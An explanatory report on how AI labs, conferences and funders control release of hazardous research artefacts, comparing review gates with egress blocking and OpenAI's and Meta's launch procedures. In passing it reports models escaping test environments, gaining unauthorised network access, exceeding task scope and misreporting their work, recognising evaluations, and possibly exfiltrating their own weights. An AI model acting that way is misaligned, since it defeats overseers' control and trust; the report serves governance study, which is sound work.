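# Releasing AI research that could enable harm: human review and egress blocking

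## What are the two ways to keep a dangerous AI artefact from spreading?

Research on artificial intelligence produces *artefacts* that other people can copy and use, such as papers, trained models, datasets, software and instructions. Most are harmless, and researchers habitually publish them. A few could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and a lab that produces one of these needs a way to keep it from spreading while still releasing the rest.

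Labs have two kinds of control, review gates and egress blocking. A *review gate* requires one or more people to decide on a proposal to publish an artefact before anyone may release it. *Egress blocking* uses technical controls to limit or stop data leaving a computer system or network. Which of them helps depends a good deal on what the artefact is and how it is getting out.

### The artefacts and their sizes

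A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned in training. They determine what the model returns for any given input, as a 2024 report by the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, explains. Anyone who has the file of weights can therefore run the model and alter it. These files are large. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites as free for anyone to download, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions an open model from the Chinese developer Z.AI with a trillion weights, which would fill a terabyte even at one byte each. A small model with ten billion weights still takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes each.

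Datasets vary widely in size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the text on which a language model first trains runs to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Each trillion needs very roughly four terabytes of storage. A specialised dataset for retraining a finished model on one subject may be a table of a few megabytes. A paper is about the same size, and figures take up most of it. Tools, meaning software that someone else can run, are also small when they consist only of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, puts a complete custom training pipeline at tens of thousands of lines, or perhaps two megabytes of text.

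A method, such as a new way of phrasing instructions to a model or a trick for tuning it, may take only a few sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable ideas in the field are this compact. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Experts they consulted said it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They found no strong link between how valuable such an idea is and how easy it is to defend. A method also tends to exist in several places, including code, internal documents and the heads of the people who worked on it, whereas weights are a single file that a lab can lock up.

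### Dual use

The usual difficulty with a dangerous artefact is *dual use*, meaning that the same artefact serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, often by doing exactly the same job. For example, a model that predicts viral fitness (how well a virus will fare after a given mutation) could help a vaccine designer prepare for the variants most likely to spread, but the same predictions could also help someone make a worse virus.

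EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds protein models, left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its model ESM-3. The company's Nick Sofroniew explained this decision in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of a US workshop. The model remained useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks, including predicting viral fitness. Sofroniew acknowledged that this made it less valuable to researchers who study viruses to develop vaccines.

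In cybersecurity, a program that lists the mistakes in source code sounds equally innocent. The code's maintainers can use the list to repair the mistakes, and an intruder can use it to get in before they do. Tse and colleagues count vulnerability research among the benefits of openly available models, since defenders can run such models on their own machines. Casper and colleagues describe offensive hacking and defensive security as closely intertwined, and treat it as an open question whether a developer can limit the harmful capability by filtering a model's training data. In both fields, whether an artefact is dangerous depends on who will use it and what they could already do without it, which nobody can tell from the file alone.

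### Why nobody can take a release back

Access to a model ranges from use inside one company, to an online service, to full publication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) places the critical boundary at the public release of the weights. After that, people can copy, modify and rehost the model where the developer cannot monitor it.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the boundary with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on servers it controlled. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights. When Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading the model more than three million times a month from Hugging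 Face, the main public repository for models.

Removing the file from the repository does little, because people who already have it can pass it on. The NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a protocol that moves files directly between users so that no single party controls the distribution. The developer also cannot rely on safeguards to keep working in the copies, because users can switch off any filter outside the model and train away the model's own refusals.

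Large models are a partial exception. The NTIA notes that they are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A legal demand to take a model down can then at least be sent to the data centre's operator. It is harder to remove a small dataset from thousands of laptops, and harder still to withdraw a published idea.

Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Withholding a useful artefact hinders legitimate work, such as that of the vaccine researchers in the ESM-3 case, but the lab can still release it if it changes its mind.

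### Four ways out

In an *approved release*, the lab intentionally publishes the artefact. In an *accidental release*, someone releases it unintentionally, for example when a researcher marks a repository as public instead of private or reveals too much while answering questions after a conference talk. A *leak* is a deliberate transfer by an *authorised insider*, a person or AI agent with legitimate access to the artefact. In a *theft*, an outsider without legitimate access gains it, for example by tricking an employee into revealing a password, and takes the artefact.

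"Authorised" describes the insider's access, not what the insider does with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise treat an employee who is allowed to open a file every day as acting without authorisation when they pass it to a stranger. AI agents belong in the definition because labs let them work with sensitive files. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) uses "insider threats" only for people, who can do more harm with the help of internal models, but it separately considers the possibility that a model tries to copy its own weights out of the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may also accidentally show restricted material to an employee who has no clearance for it.

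A review gate controls the first of these routes. The researcher submits the artefact, and reviewers weigh the good and harm it could do before making a decision. Their decision can be more specific than yes or no. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) breaks a release down into what goes out, when, and to whom, and reviewers can adjust each of these.

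Egress blocking controls data as it leaves a network. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one form, a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the company's model weights. Because the weights are so large, Anthropic expects a low enough limit to make them very difficult to remove before someone notices. Another form is *data-loss prevention*, software that inspects outgoing files and messages and blocks or reports those that match its rules.

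| Way out | Review gate | Egress blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Approved release | Decides whether it happens | Has to let the approved files through |
| Accidental release | Helps only if a reviewer sees the material first | Helps if the transfer crosses a guarded boundary and breaks a rule |
| Leak by an authorised insider | No hold on someone who never asks | Can slow or stop large files, weak on small ones |
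| Theft by an outsider | No hold | Can slow or stop large files, even after a break-in |

In practice the categories overlap. An outsider may bribe an insider, and software cannot distinguish a thief using a stolen password from the employee it belongs to. Neither control covers speech unless the speaker brings the talk to a reviewer beforehand. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human channels like these, including staff who reveal things in casual conversation.

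### One model, from folder to repository

Suppose a researcher takes an openly available protein model with ten billion weights and *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. She uses 40,000 laboratory measurements of how single mutations in a virus's surface protein affect its binding to human cells, because she wants to help vaccine makers see which variants to prepare for. She ends up with a folder containing the new weights (20 gigabytes), the training set (a table of about 4 megabytes), and a four-sentence note on the trick that made the training work. The result, which this report will call the binding model, is invented but realistic.

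While the folder stays on the lab's own machines, neither control has anything to act on. When she decides to work from home and starts copying it to a private storage account, data begin to cross the lab's boundary. Twenty gigabytes are going to an unfamiliar address, and a rate limit holds up traffic like this while an alarm reports it. The training set would still go through as easily as a set of slides, unless the lab has written a data-loss rule that recognises it. She could also type the four sentences into a chat window instead.

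Some weeks later she wants to publish, and the lab's rules require a review first. The reviewers ask who needs the model and what someone with bad intentions could get from it. They may well conclude that the table worries them more than the weights, even though it is the smaller file, because it lists which mutations make the virus bind more tightly and a reader can use it without the model. They could then approve the weights and hold back the table, publish in stages, or give access only to applicants they have vetted.

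Suppose the reviewers approve the weights but not the training set. Someone must then make an exception in the egress controls so that the weights can be uploaded to the public repository. If that exception allows any upload of up to 20 gigabytes, it will also allow the 4-megabyte training set. A researcher who selects the whole folder instead of the one file will then accidentally release data that the reviewers had refused to release. A careful lab would restrict the exception to the exact file they approved. Once strangers have begun to download the files from the repository, neither human review nor egress blocking can stop them from spreading.

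In a worse version of the story, the reviewers refuse to release anything, the researcher thinks they are wrong, and she posts the table from her home computer, where she has kept a copy since she took her work home. This is a leak, but the review gate did not technically fail, because she had stopped using it. In another version, an outsider obtains her password. He could extract the table quickly, but extracting the weights would be slow.

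### Judgement without force, force without judgement

Only the reviewers in this story could consider whether releasing the binding model was wise. They could weigh its value to vaccine makers against its value to an attacker, and recognize that a 4-megabyte table mattered more than a file five thousand times its size. But they could do this only because the researcher came to them. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that many people who develop AI tools for biology do not care about publications and have "completely sidestepped this entire process", posting models on their own websites. He was talking about scientific publishing. A lab has more authority over its employees than a journal has over strangers, but its review also depends on people submitting their work.

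Egress blocking does not depend on such cooperation, so it applies to careless employees and thieves alike. But it cannot assess what a file means or what it will be used for. A rate limit measures how much data is moving and where to, and data-loss software checks whether a file fits a pattern. The binding model is the same sequence of bytes whether it is going to a vaccine laboratory or to someone who intends harm. A harmless 20-gigabyte video archive would run into the same rate limit as the model.

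A lab can combine the two controls by allowing uploads only of files that reviewers have approved. The reviewers' decision then applies even to people who would rather have skipped review, at least for artefacts that the blocking can recognise. In the researcher's folder, those are the weights and perhaps the table, if the rule is well written. Blocking can't stop her from repeating the four-sentence note from memory, so the lab has to rely on her not to share it.

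## Who decides inside an AI lab whether something is released?

The reviewers of the binding model could approve its weights and hold back its training table because their lab had given them that authority. Real labs mostly choose for themselves who has it. OpenAI and Meta have published their procedures for launching a model, which are broadly alike. Staff test the model, executives approve the launch, and the board oversees the executives. The companies differ in who can stop a launch and in how much they say about it.

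The descriptions of both procedures come from the companies themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, points out that outsiders cannot verify whether a developer follows its safety framework or whether the framework works.

### OpenAI: advisers recommend, executives decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. It reaches "Critical"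 if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before launching it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to launch the model. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough for Critical, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

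A decision then goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model and describe what it can do in a capabilities report. A safeguards report describes the protections. OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports. It assesses how much risk remains and makes a recommendation, as OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains.
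3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees these decisions.
5. OpenAI publishes its findings when it releases a frontier model, meaning one of its most capable.

The people who know most about the risk therefore advise, and the executives can overrule them. The board committee has more power. It can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. This is close to a veto, since the delay can last as long as the concerns do.

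OpenAI has since changed parts of this procedure. In May 2026 it added a separate document on legal compliance and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that in many cases dated to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In July, OpenAI models under test had also broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository.

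OpenAI had to apply its thresholds to incomplete evidence with Astra, a model it was preparing at the time. Preliminary tests did not establish that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, but OpenAI could not rule it out. While it continued testing, the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model before deployment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. These outside evaluators could contribute evidence, but OpenAI would make the final determination.

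In the same month, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). A safety requirement can evidently delay a model long before anyone proposes to launch it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends this idea to every stage of a model's development and use. A model begins in research, where it runs in isolated environments. It may then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

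The November post is vaguer about who decides than the 2025 framework, which gives the Safety Advisory Group a definite place in the decision sequence. In the post, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. This may only mean that routine decisions need not go that far up, but outsiders cannot tell which decisions do.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

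On Monday 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had chosen not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained it in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and what it was authorised to do, or for how it reported its work to users. These failings are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent needs a file in a folder it has no permission to open. If it opens the folder anyway and then reports only that the program works again, the user has no reason to look into how it made the repair.

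According to Jain, OpenAI faces a trade-off. A model that always stops at the first obstacle stays within its scope but is no use for difficult work, a failing Jain called "laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The statement does not give persistence as the cause of the other problems, but training a model to get past obstacles could plausibly also make it more likely to get past those that people put there on purpose.

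Both grounds concern how the model behaved when given ordinary work. Neither is a capability threshold from the Preparedness Framework, and Jain did not say that the model could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. Jain judged the model's behaviour against what the statement called an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". (*Alignment* here means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.) OpenAI's reviewers were therefore applying a broader standard than the 2025 framework's table of thresholds. This makes the review stricter but also harder to predict, because the public cannot look up what the standard requires.

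CBS News attributes the decision to the company as a whole and does not report whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended holding the model back or whether the board committee took part. Shortly before the decision, in July, Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI and Jain replaced him as interim safety head, as the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. The safety department now reports to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the merger would let safety engineers influence launch decisions much earlier. However, a safety team may have less independence when its manager also answers for the progress of the research. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against this worry, since the interim head of the merged safety department publicly defended withholding a finished product.

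OpenAI also had strong reasons to be careful at the time of the decision. On 20 September, a research model in training had exploited a flaw in how OpenAI had configured DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Days before Jain's statement, the company had also disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A company under that much scrutiny might refuse a launch it would otherwise have allowed.

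In its November post, OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. This suggests that OpenAI postponed the release more than it finally refused it. OpenAI could still release the model after further training, or move on to a successor and never release it.

### Meta: two executives assess, and one must approve

Meta introduced its current procedure in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The company's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out the procedure in three stages: "anticipate", "evaluate and mitigate", and "decide".

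The process starts while the model is still in development. Staff write down what they expect the model to be able to do and how they plan to deploy it, which can range from purely internal use to an open release. They compare it with similar models and hold workshops with experts to imagine how someone might use it to cause a catastrophe. The planned form of release determines which tests the model has to undergo.

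Testers then usually evaluate a version of the model without its safety mitigations. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign the model one of three risk levels. A model at "moderate or lower" could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophes Meta has considered. A "high" model could do so once deployed, and Meta commits to deploying it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A model is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a catastrophe, or if deploying it would enable an attack that nothing else makes possible and Meta cannot mitigate that risk.

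At Meta, a test score can stop a launch without anyone deciding to stop it. Meta gives its models simple hacking exercises in several categories, with ten attempts at each. A model that scores 75% or more in any category provisionally counts as high risk, and Meta will not deploy it as planned until testers have tried it on harder and more realistic attacks.

After the engineers have added safeguards, the research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines if needed. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. A later passage requires the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director, to approve every deployment. The Director can therefore assess and object but cannot overrule the Chief AI Officer or approve a launch alone, even though the earlier wording suggests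 that either executive could approve one.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, has to approve releases on safety grounds. According to *Meta Reopens Its Models*, an analysis for the consultancy Futurum (Patience, 2026), he also publicly confirmed Meta's plan to publish the weights of a version of its model Muse Spark 1.2. It is harder to refuse a release after promising it, though the safety assessment may have been well under way by then, and Patience notes that the phrase "an open weight version" leaves Meta room to withhold the full model.

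Meta also has a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company, and an internal governance function that checks on the product teams. Employees can anonymously report breaches of the framework or a substantial danger to the public, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. But their reports go to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so anyone who thinks these two executives approved a dangerous model would be complaining to them. The channel also offers little to someone like the researcher with the binding model, whose complaint would be that the reviewers were too strict.

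### What Meta published about Muse Spark

Meta has promised to publish a preparedness report on every closed or open release of a frontier model. This is an improvement on its earlier practice. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that Meta had recently released its most advanced series of open-weight models without any public assessment against its framework, which did not then commit it to disclosing one. The new promise still leaves Meta some discretion, since the report need only appear "in a timely manner" in connection with the deployment and Meta may redact trade secrets.

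Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, names the two roles that decided the model's risk level, in consultation with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Before safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk in chemistry and biology because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone trying to make a weapon. After safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower and approved the model for use in its assistant, Meta AI.

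A reader can check part of this reasoning. Meta's framework gives an example of an acceptable score on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could support the development of biological weapons. In this example, the deployed system must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when a user tries typical tricks to get around the refusals. The report gives a refusal rate of 98% for Muse Spark without such tricks. The 40% bar is low, since a system could meet it while giving unsafe answers to more than half of the attacks.

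Apollo Research, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, also tested Muse Spark and found that it recognised that it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. This matters to a reviewer because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. Meta investigated and found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. It went ahead with the release. As at OpenAI, outsiders could raise a problem, and the company then judged how serious it was.

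The report also shows that a launch can involve several decisions. Before the final approval, Meta gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of its users, which also required someone's approval. It did this after a preliminary assessment and with the model's chemistry and biology safeguards switched on.

Most importantly for open-weight releases, the approval covered only use without access to the weights. Meta assumed that users would not have Muse Spark's weights, so it did not test what would happen if an attacker retrained the model to be harmful. That assumption fails for an open release. In that case, Meta's framework requires testers to consider attackers who can train the model further, and to train it themselves in the dangerous subject to find the upper limit of what it can do. OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it published gpt-oss. Meta must also update its preparedness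 report when a closed model becomes an open one. The approval of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta launched with closed weights on 5 August 2026, therefore could not simply carry over to the open version that the company promised five days later.

Labs make some risky decisions before any launch. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta about security incidents, including one in which a model had tried to gain unauthorised access during an evaluation. The letter contains questions about what approval process Meta follows before it runs a model, internally or externally, that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests than usual, and who may authorise this. Labs have good reason to run such models, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every request. But a test can affect the outside world if the model gets out of the test environment,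 and an approval procedure that starts only when someone proposes a release would be too late to prevent that.

### What Meta's board can do

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter published on 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed. He says Meta "is implementing" a structure in which its independent board has the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) describes the same two powers. News reports soon credited the letter with giving Meta's independent directors authority over model releases, and the text largely supports that reading.

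Approving criteria is different from approving releases. The letter does not say whether directors who found that a model failed the criteria could stop its release or only report the failure. It also does not say whether they would review a model before or after its release. Once a model's weights are public, a review could at most improve the next decision. The phrase "is implementing" also suggests that the structure was not yet complete when Zuckerberg wrote.

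According to the newsletter Sources, a new independent committee of the board will hold these powers, but the letter refers only to "our independent board of directors". The framework from April does not resolve this, since it predates the letter and gives the board only general oversight of product and regulatory compliance.

Patience regards the change as a meaningful concession from a company that its founder controls, but adds that its real test will come when a model at the very frontier is up for release, which had not happened when he wrote. Zuckerberg's control of Meta is a reason for caution, since directors may find it hard to oppose him. He also argues in the letter that delaying American models by even a month could put the country's lead at risk, and that the most dangerous course would be for labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. Independent directors might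 balance these views or adopt criteria that reflect them.

| Procedure | Trigger | Who decides | Independence | Possible outcomes | Second look or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model launch | A frontier model is to move from research to internal use, or to the public | Leadership, usually on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The advisers are company leaders | Approve, add safeguards, hold back | A board committee can delay a release |
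| Meta, model launch | A new or significantly changed frontier model, or a closed model that is to become open | The Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk | Both are executives, and one supervises the other | Approve, test further, add safeguards | Staff can report breaches, but the same two executives receive the reports |
| Meta, board powers announced in August 2026 | New safety criteria, and each model release | Independent directors | Outside management, in a founder-controlled company | Approve the criteria, review whether releases meet them | The letter mentions none |

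### Papers, datasets and tools

These procedures all apply to models. Labs also produce papers, datasets and tools, but have published much less about who approves those. Some labs do control their release; Google DeepMind, for example, embargoes certain papers.

Suppose the researcher with the binding model worked at OpenAI. In biology, the High threshold in OpenAI's framework covers models that help "novices", people with only a basic technical background, create known threats. Her table of mutations would mean little to them. The Critical threshold covers help for experts, but only if the model enables them to develop something highly dangerous and new. A table that saves a skilled virologist a few months of work could meet neither definition. Both thresholds also describe the capabilities of an AI system, and her table is not an AI system.

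At Meta she would have a similar problem. One catastrophe in the company's framework is highly skilled groups developing new biological weapons, which is closer to what her data might enable. But the assessments start with a frontier model, and hers is small and specialised. The company-wide review of new launches might catch it if she released it as a product. Her four-sentence note on the training trick would more likely go out in a paper. When Meta lists what it shares with the world, it says that releasing model weights is subject to the framework's processes, but it sets no such condition for research papers.

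Safety reports can be dangerous to publish. A complete account of how a model might help make a weapon would be useful to someone who wanted to make one, and a complete account of the safeguards would help that person evade them. Meta leaves out the detailed steps of its threat scenarios for this reason, and its report on Muse Spark does not describe all the safeguards. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for these reports, so the same person helps decide whether the model is safe and how much the public can learn about the reasons for that decision.

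Some research groups have instead written policies for *information hazards*, meaning knowledge that could cause harm if it spread. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, announced in 2018 that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a policy in 2022 that sorts projects into secret, private and public. Such policies suit ideas better than a launch procedure does, because they apply before anyone has written a paper or trained a model. If nobody decides whether to release a researcher's note, it stays internal under MIRI's rule but goes out under a launch procedure that covers only frontier models. The drawback of secrecy by default is that outside researchers cannot check or build on work that may be harmless.

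A lab's refusal to release something binds only that lab. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a developer should publish a model's weights, so one company is free to release what another considers too dangerous. They contrast Meta, which had updated its framework, with the French developer Mistral, which at the time had published a way of moderating what users type into its models but no plan for testing what the models could do.

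## What reviews do conferences, funders and laws require?

The researcher with the binding model may work somewhere that has no release procedure. She might still need a place at a conference, a grant, or a government's permission to send her files abroad, and whoever provides these can set conditions. Some of them review her plans before she does the work, others see the work only after she has published it, and few can stop a release.

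### Conferences: authors assess themselves

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper and rejects papers without one. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) reprints the checklist's 16 questions and the guidelines for answering them. Question 11 asks whether the paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators or datasets scraped from the internet.

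Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. On this question, "N/A" means that the paper "poses no such risks", so authors decide whether the question applies to them. Dening and colleagues chose "N/A", which is reasonable for a comparison of statistical methods that predict the time until an event such as a death, but someone with a more dangerous artefact could give the same answer. The general instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also allow "NA" when the relevant information is not available, which makes the answer somewhat ambiguous.

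A "yes" can also refer to weak safeguards. The guidelines' examples include safety filters, which users can remove from a downloaded model, and usage rules, which are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited this.

The safeguards question would cover the binding model's weights and training table, but not the four-sentence note on how to train it. The note would come under question 10, on benefits and harms to society. Under that question's guidelines, authors should discuss misuse if their work has a direct path to a harmful application. The guidelines include a better image generator, which people could use for deepfakes, but exclude a generic algorithm that makes all neural networks train faster. A trick for training models of viral binding falls between these two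 examples.

### What conference reviewers can do about the answer

Reviewers can see the answers and take them into account. But under the NeurIPS 2026 main track handbook, a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and reviewers should reward authors for being open about possible harms. This makes honesty less risky for authors, but it also means that an author can admit to having no safeguards and still have the paper accepted. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), for example, answers "no" to the safeguards question and explains that the model is public but the paper sets out no usage restrictions or filters. That paper concerns a statistical method and probably poses little danger, but authors could give the same answer for a riskier model.

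A reviewer can flag a paper for an ethics review, and "safety and security" is one of the categories on the form. Ethics reviewers then comment on the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. They cannot reject the paper, but the program chairs can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases. The handbook also lets reviewers themselves ask for a revision or recommend rejection if a paper fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method.

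Conferences rarely reject papers on ethical grounds. NeurIPS (2026), in its call for ethics reviewers, describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and says that authors whose papers were rejected in the past received guidance and an invitation to resubmit. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds. The following year, ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 submissions, and the ethics chairs considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance (NeurIPS, 2022). These figures cover every kind of ethical problem, including privacy and the treatment of research participants, so dangerous releases can account for only some of them.

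The conference's ethics code also asks authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, and encourages them to make code and weights accessible so that outsiders can examine them. The checklist allows authors to restrict access, for example to registered users, if other researchers have some way to verify the results. The researcher could therefore withhold her table from the public and still submit the paper, but she would have to arrange restricted access for other researchers.

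The main weakness of conference review is that it can come after the research is already public. NeurIPS allows authors to post a *preprint*, a public version of a paper that has not yet passed review, before or during review. Anthony Gitter told the National Academies workshop that developers who publish this way can release weights, code and data at any stage, on almost any platform. The main ethics review for NeurIPS 2026 ran from 6 to 20 July, by which time an author could have had a model online for months. NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to look for preprints, to keep authors anonymous, so an ethics reviewer might recommend restricting access to weights without knowing that they are already public.

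Even if a conference rejects a paper, the authors can still publish it on their own website. Journals can't prevent this either, although they can put more pressure on authors who need a formal publication, as happened in the dispute over two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2011 and 2012.

### How often authors declare a risk

The best figures come from another conference, EMNLP 2025, which covers language processing. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers accepted there. One of the 23 questions is whether authors discussed any potential risks of their work, such as dual use, bias or surveillance. They report that 53% of authors dismissed the risks. Of those in the main track who answered "no", 17.1% gave no justification, the highest share for any question.

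Jinnath and Zhao see this as evidence that authors comply only superficially. But some of the dismissals must be correct, since a paper on the grammar of a rare language may have no harmful use worth discussing. The study does not establish how many of the papers were dangerous. It also found that some "yes" answers were wrong, because the authors cited a limitations section that dealt only with technical matters. Reviewers would have to read the cited sections to notice this, which Jinnath and Zhao think they rarely have time to do.

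Security conferences have stricter rules. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compared the 2026 requirements of six such conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that do not comply. USENIX Security has the most demanding requirements. Authors must analyse who could be harmed, list what they have done to reduce the harm or admit which risks remain, and explain why they decided to go ahead. Only two of the six conferences mention dual use or misuse, and neither requires every author to address it.

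Happe and Cito also examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. An attacker could point such agents at a new target, so "not applicable" would be a poor answer for any of these papers. While 57% of the papers acknowledged dual use, only 15% reported a concrete measure against it, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to such agents. The code was public for 39%, and only 7% explicitly withheld or restricted it for security reasons. By contrast, 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment.

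Most of these papers predate the 2026 rules, so the figures cannot show whether the rules work. The figures also cover only what authors reported, and some may have taken precautions without mentioning them. Still, the gap between 57% and 15% suggests that asking authors to name a danger does not get many of them to act on it.

### Funders and universities: review before the work begins

A funder can intervene earlier than a conference, before there is anything to release. The Bio Funders Compact, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched in 2024, encourages governments, foundations and investors to review biological risks before they fund a project. Jaime Yassif of the Initiative told the National Academies workshop that the compact's founding members increasingly consider computational models and how researchers share them. Membership is voluntary, and developers who need no outside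 money can avoid funders' reviews.

The US government has more leverage because it funds so much of the country's biology. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy on two overlapping kinds of research. *Dual-use research of concern* is life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to do serious harm. The other kind concerns pathogens that an experiment might make more capable of causing a pandemic. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and set out a review in several steps:

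1. The lead researcher checks whether the project involves a biological agent covered by the policy and could produce one of the listed results, such as a virus that spreads more easily.
2. A review body at the university or institute checks this assessment and weighs the risks against the benefits.
3. If the project falls under the policy, the institution drafts a plan to reduce the risks, which can cover how the researchers will communicate their results.
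4. The funding agency decides whether to approve the plan and pay for the work.

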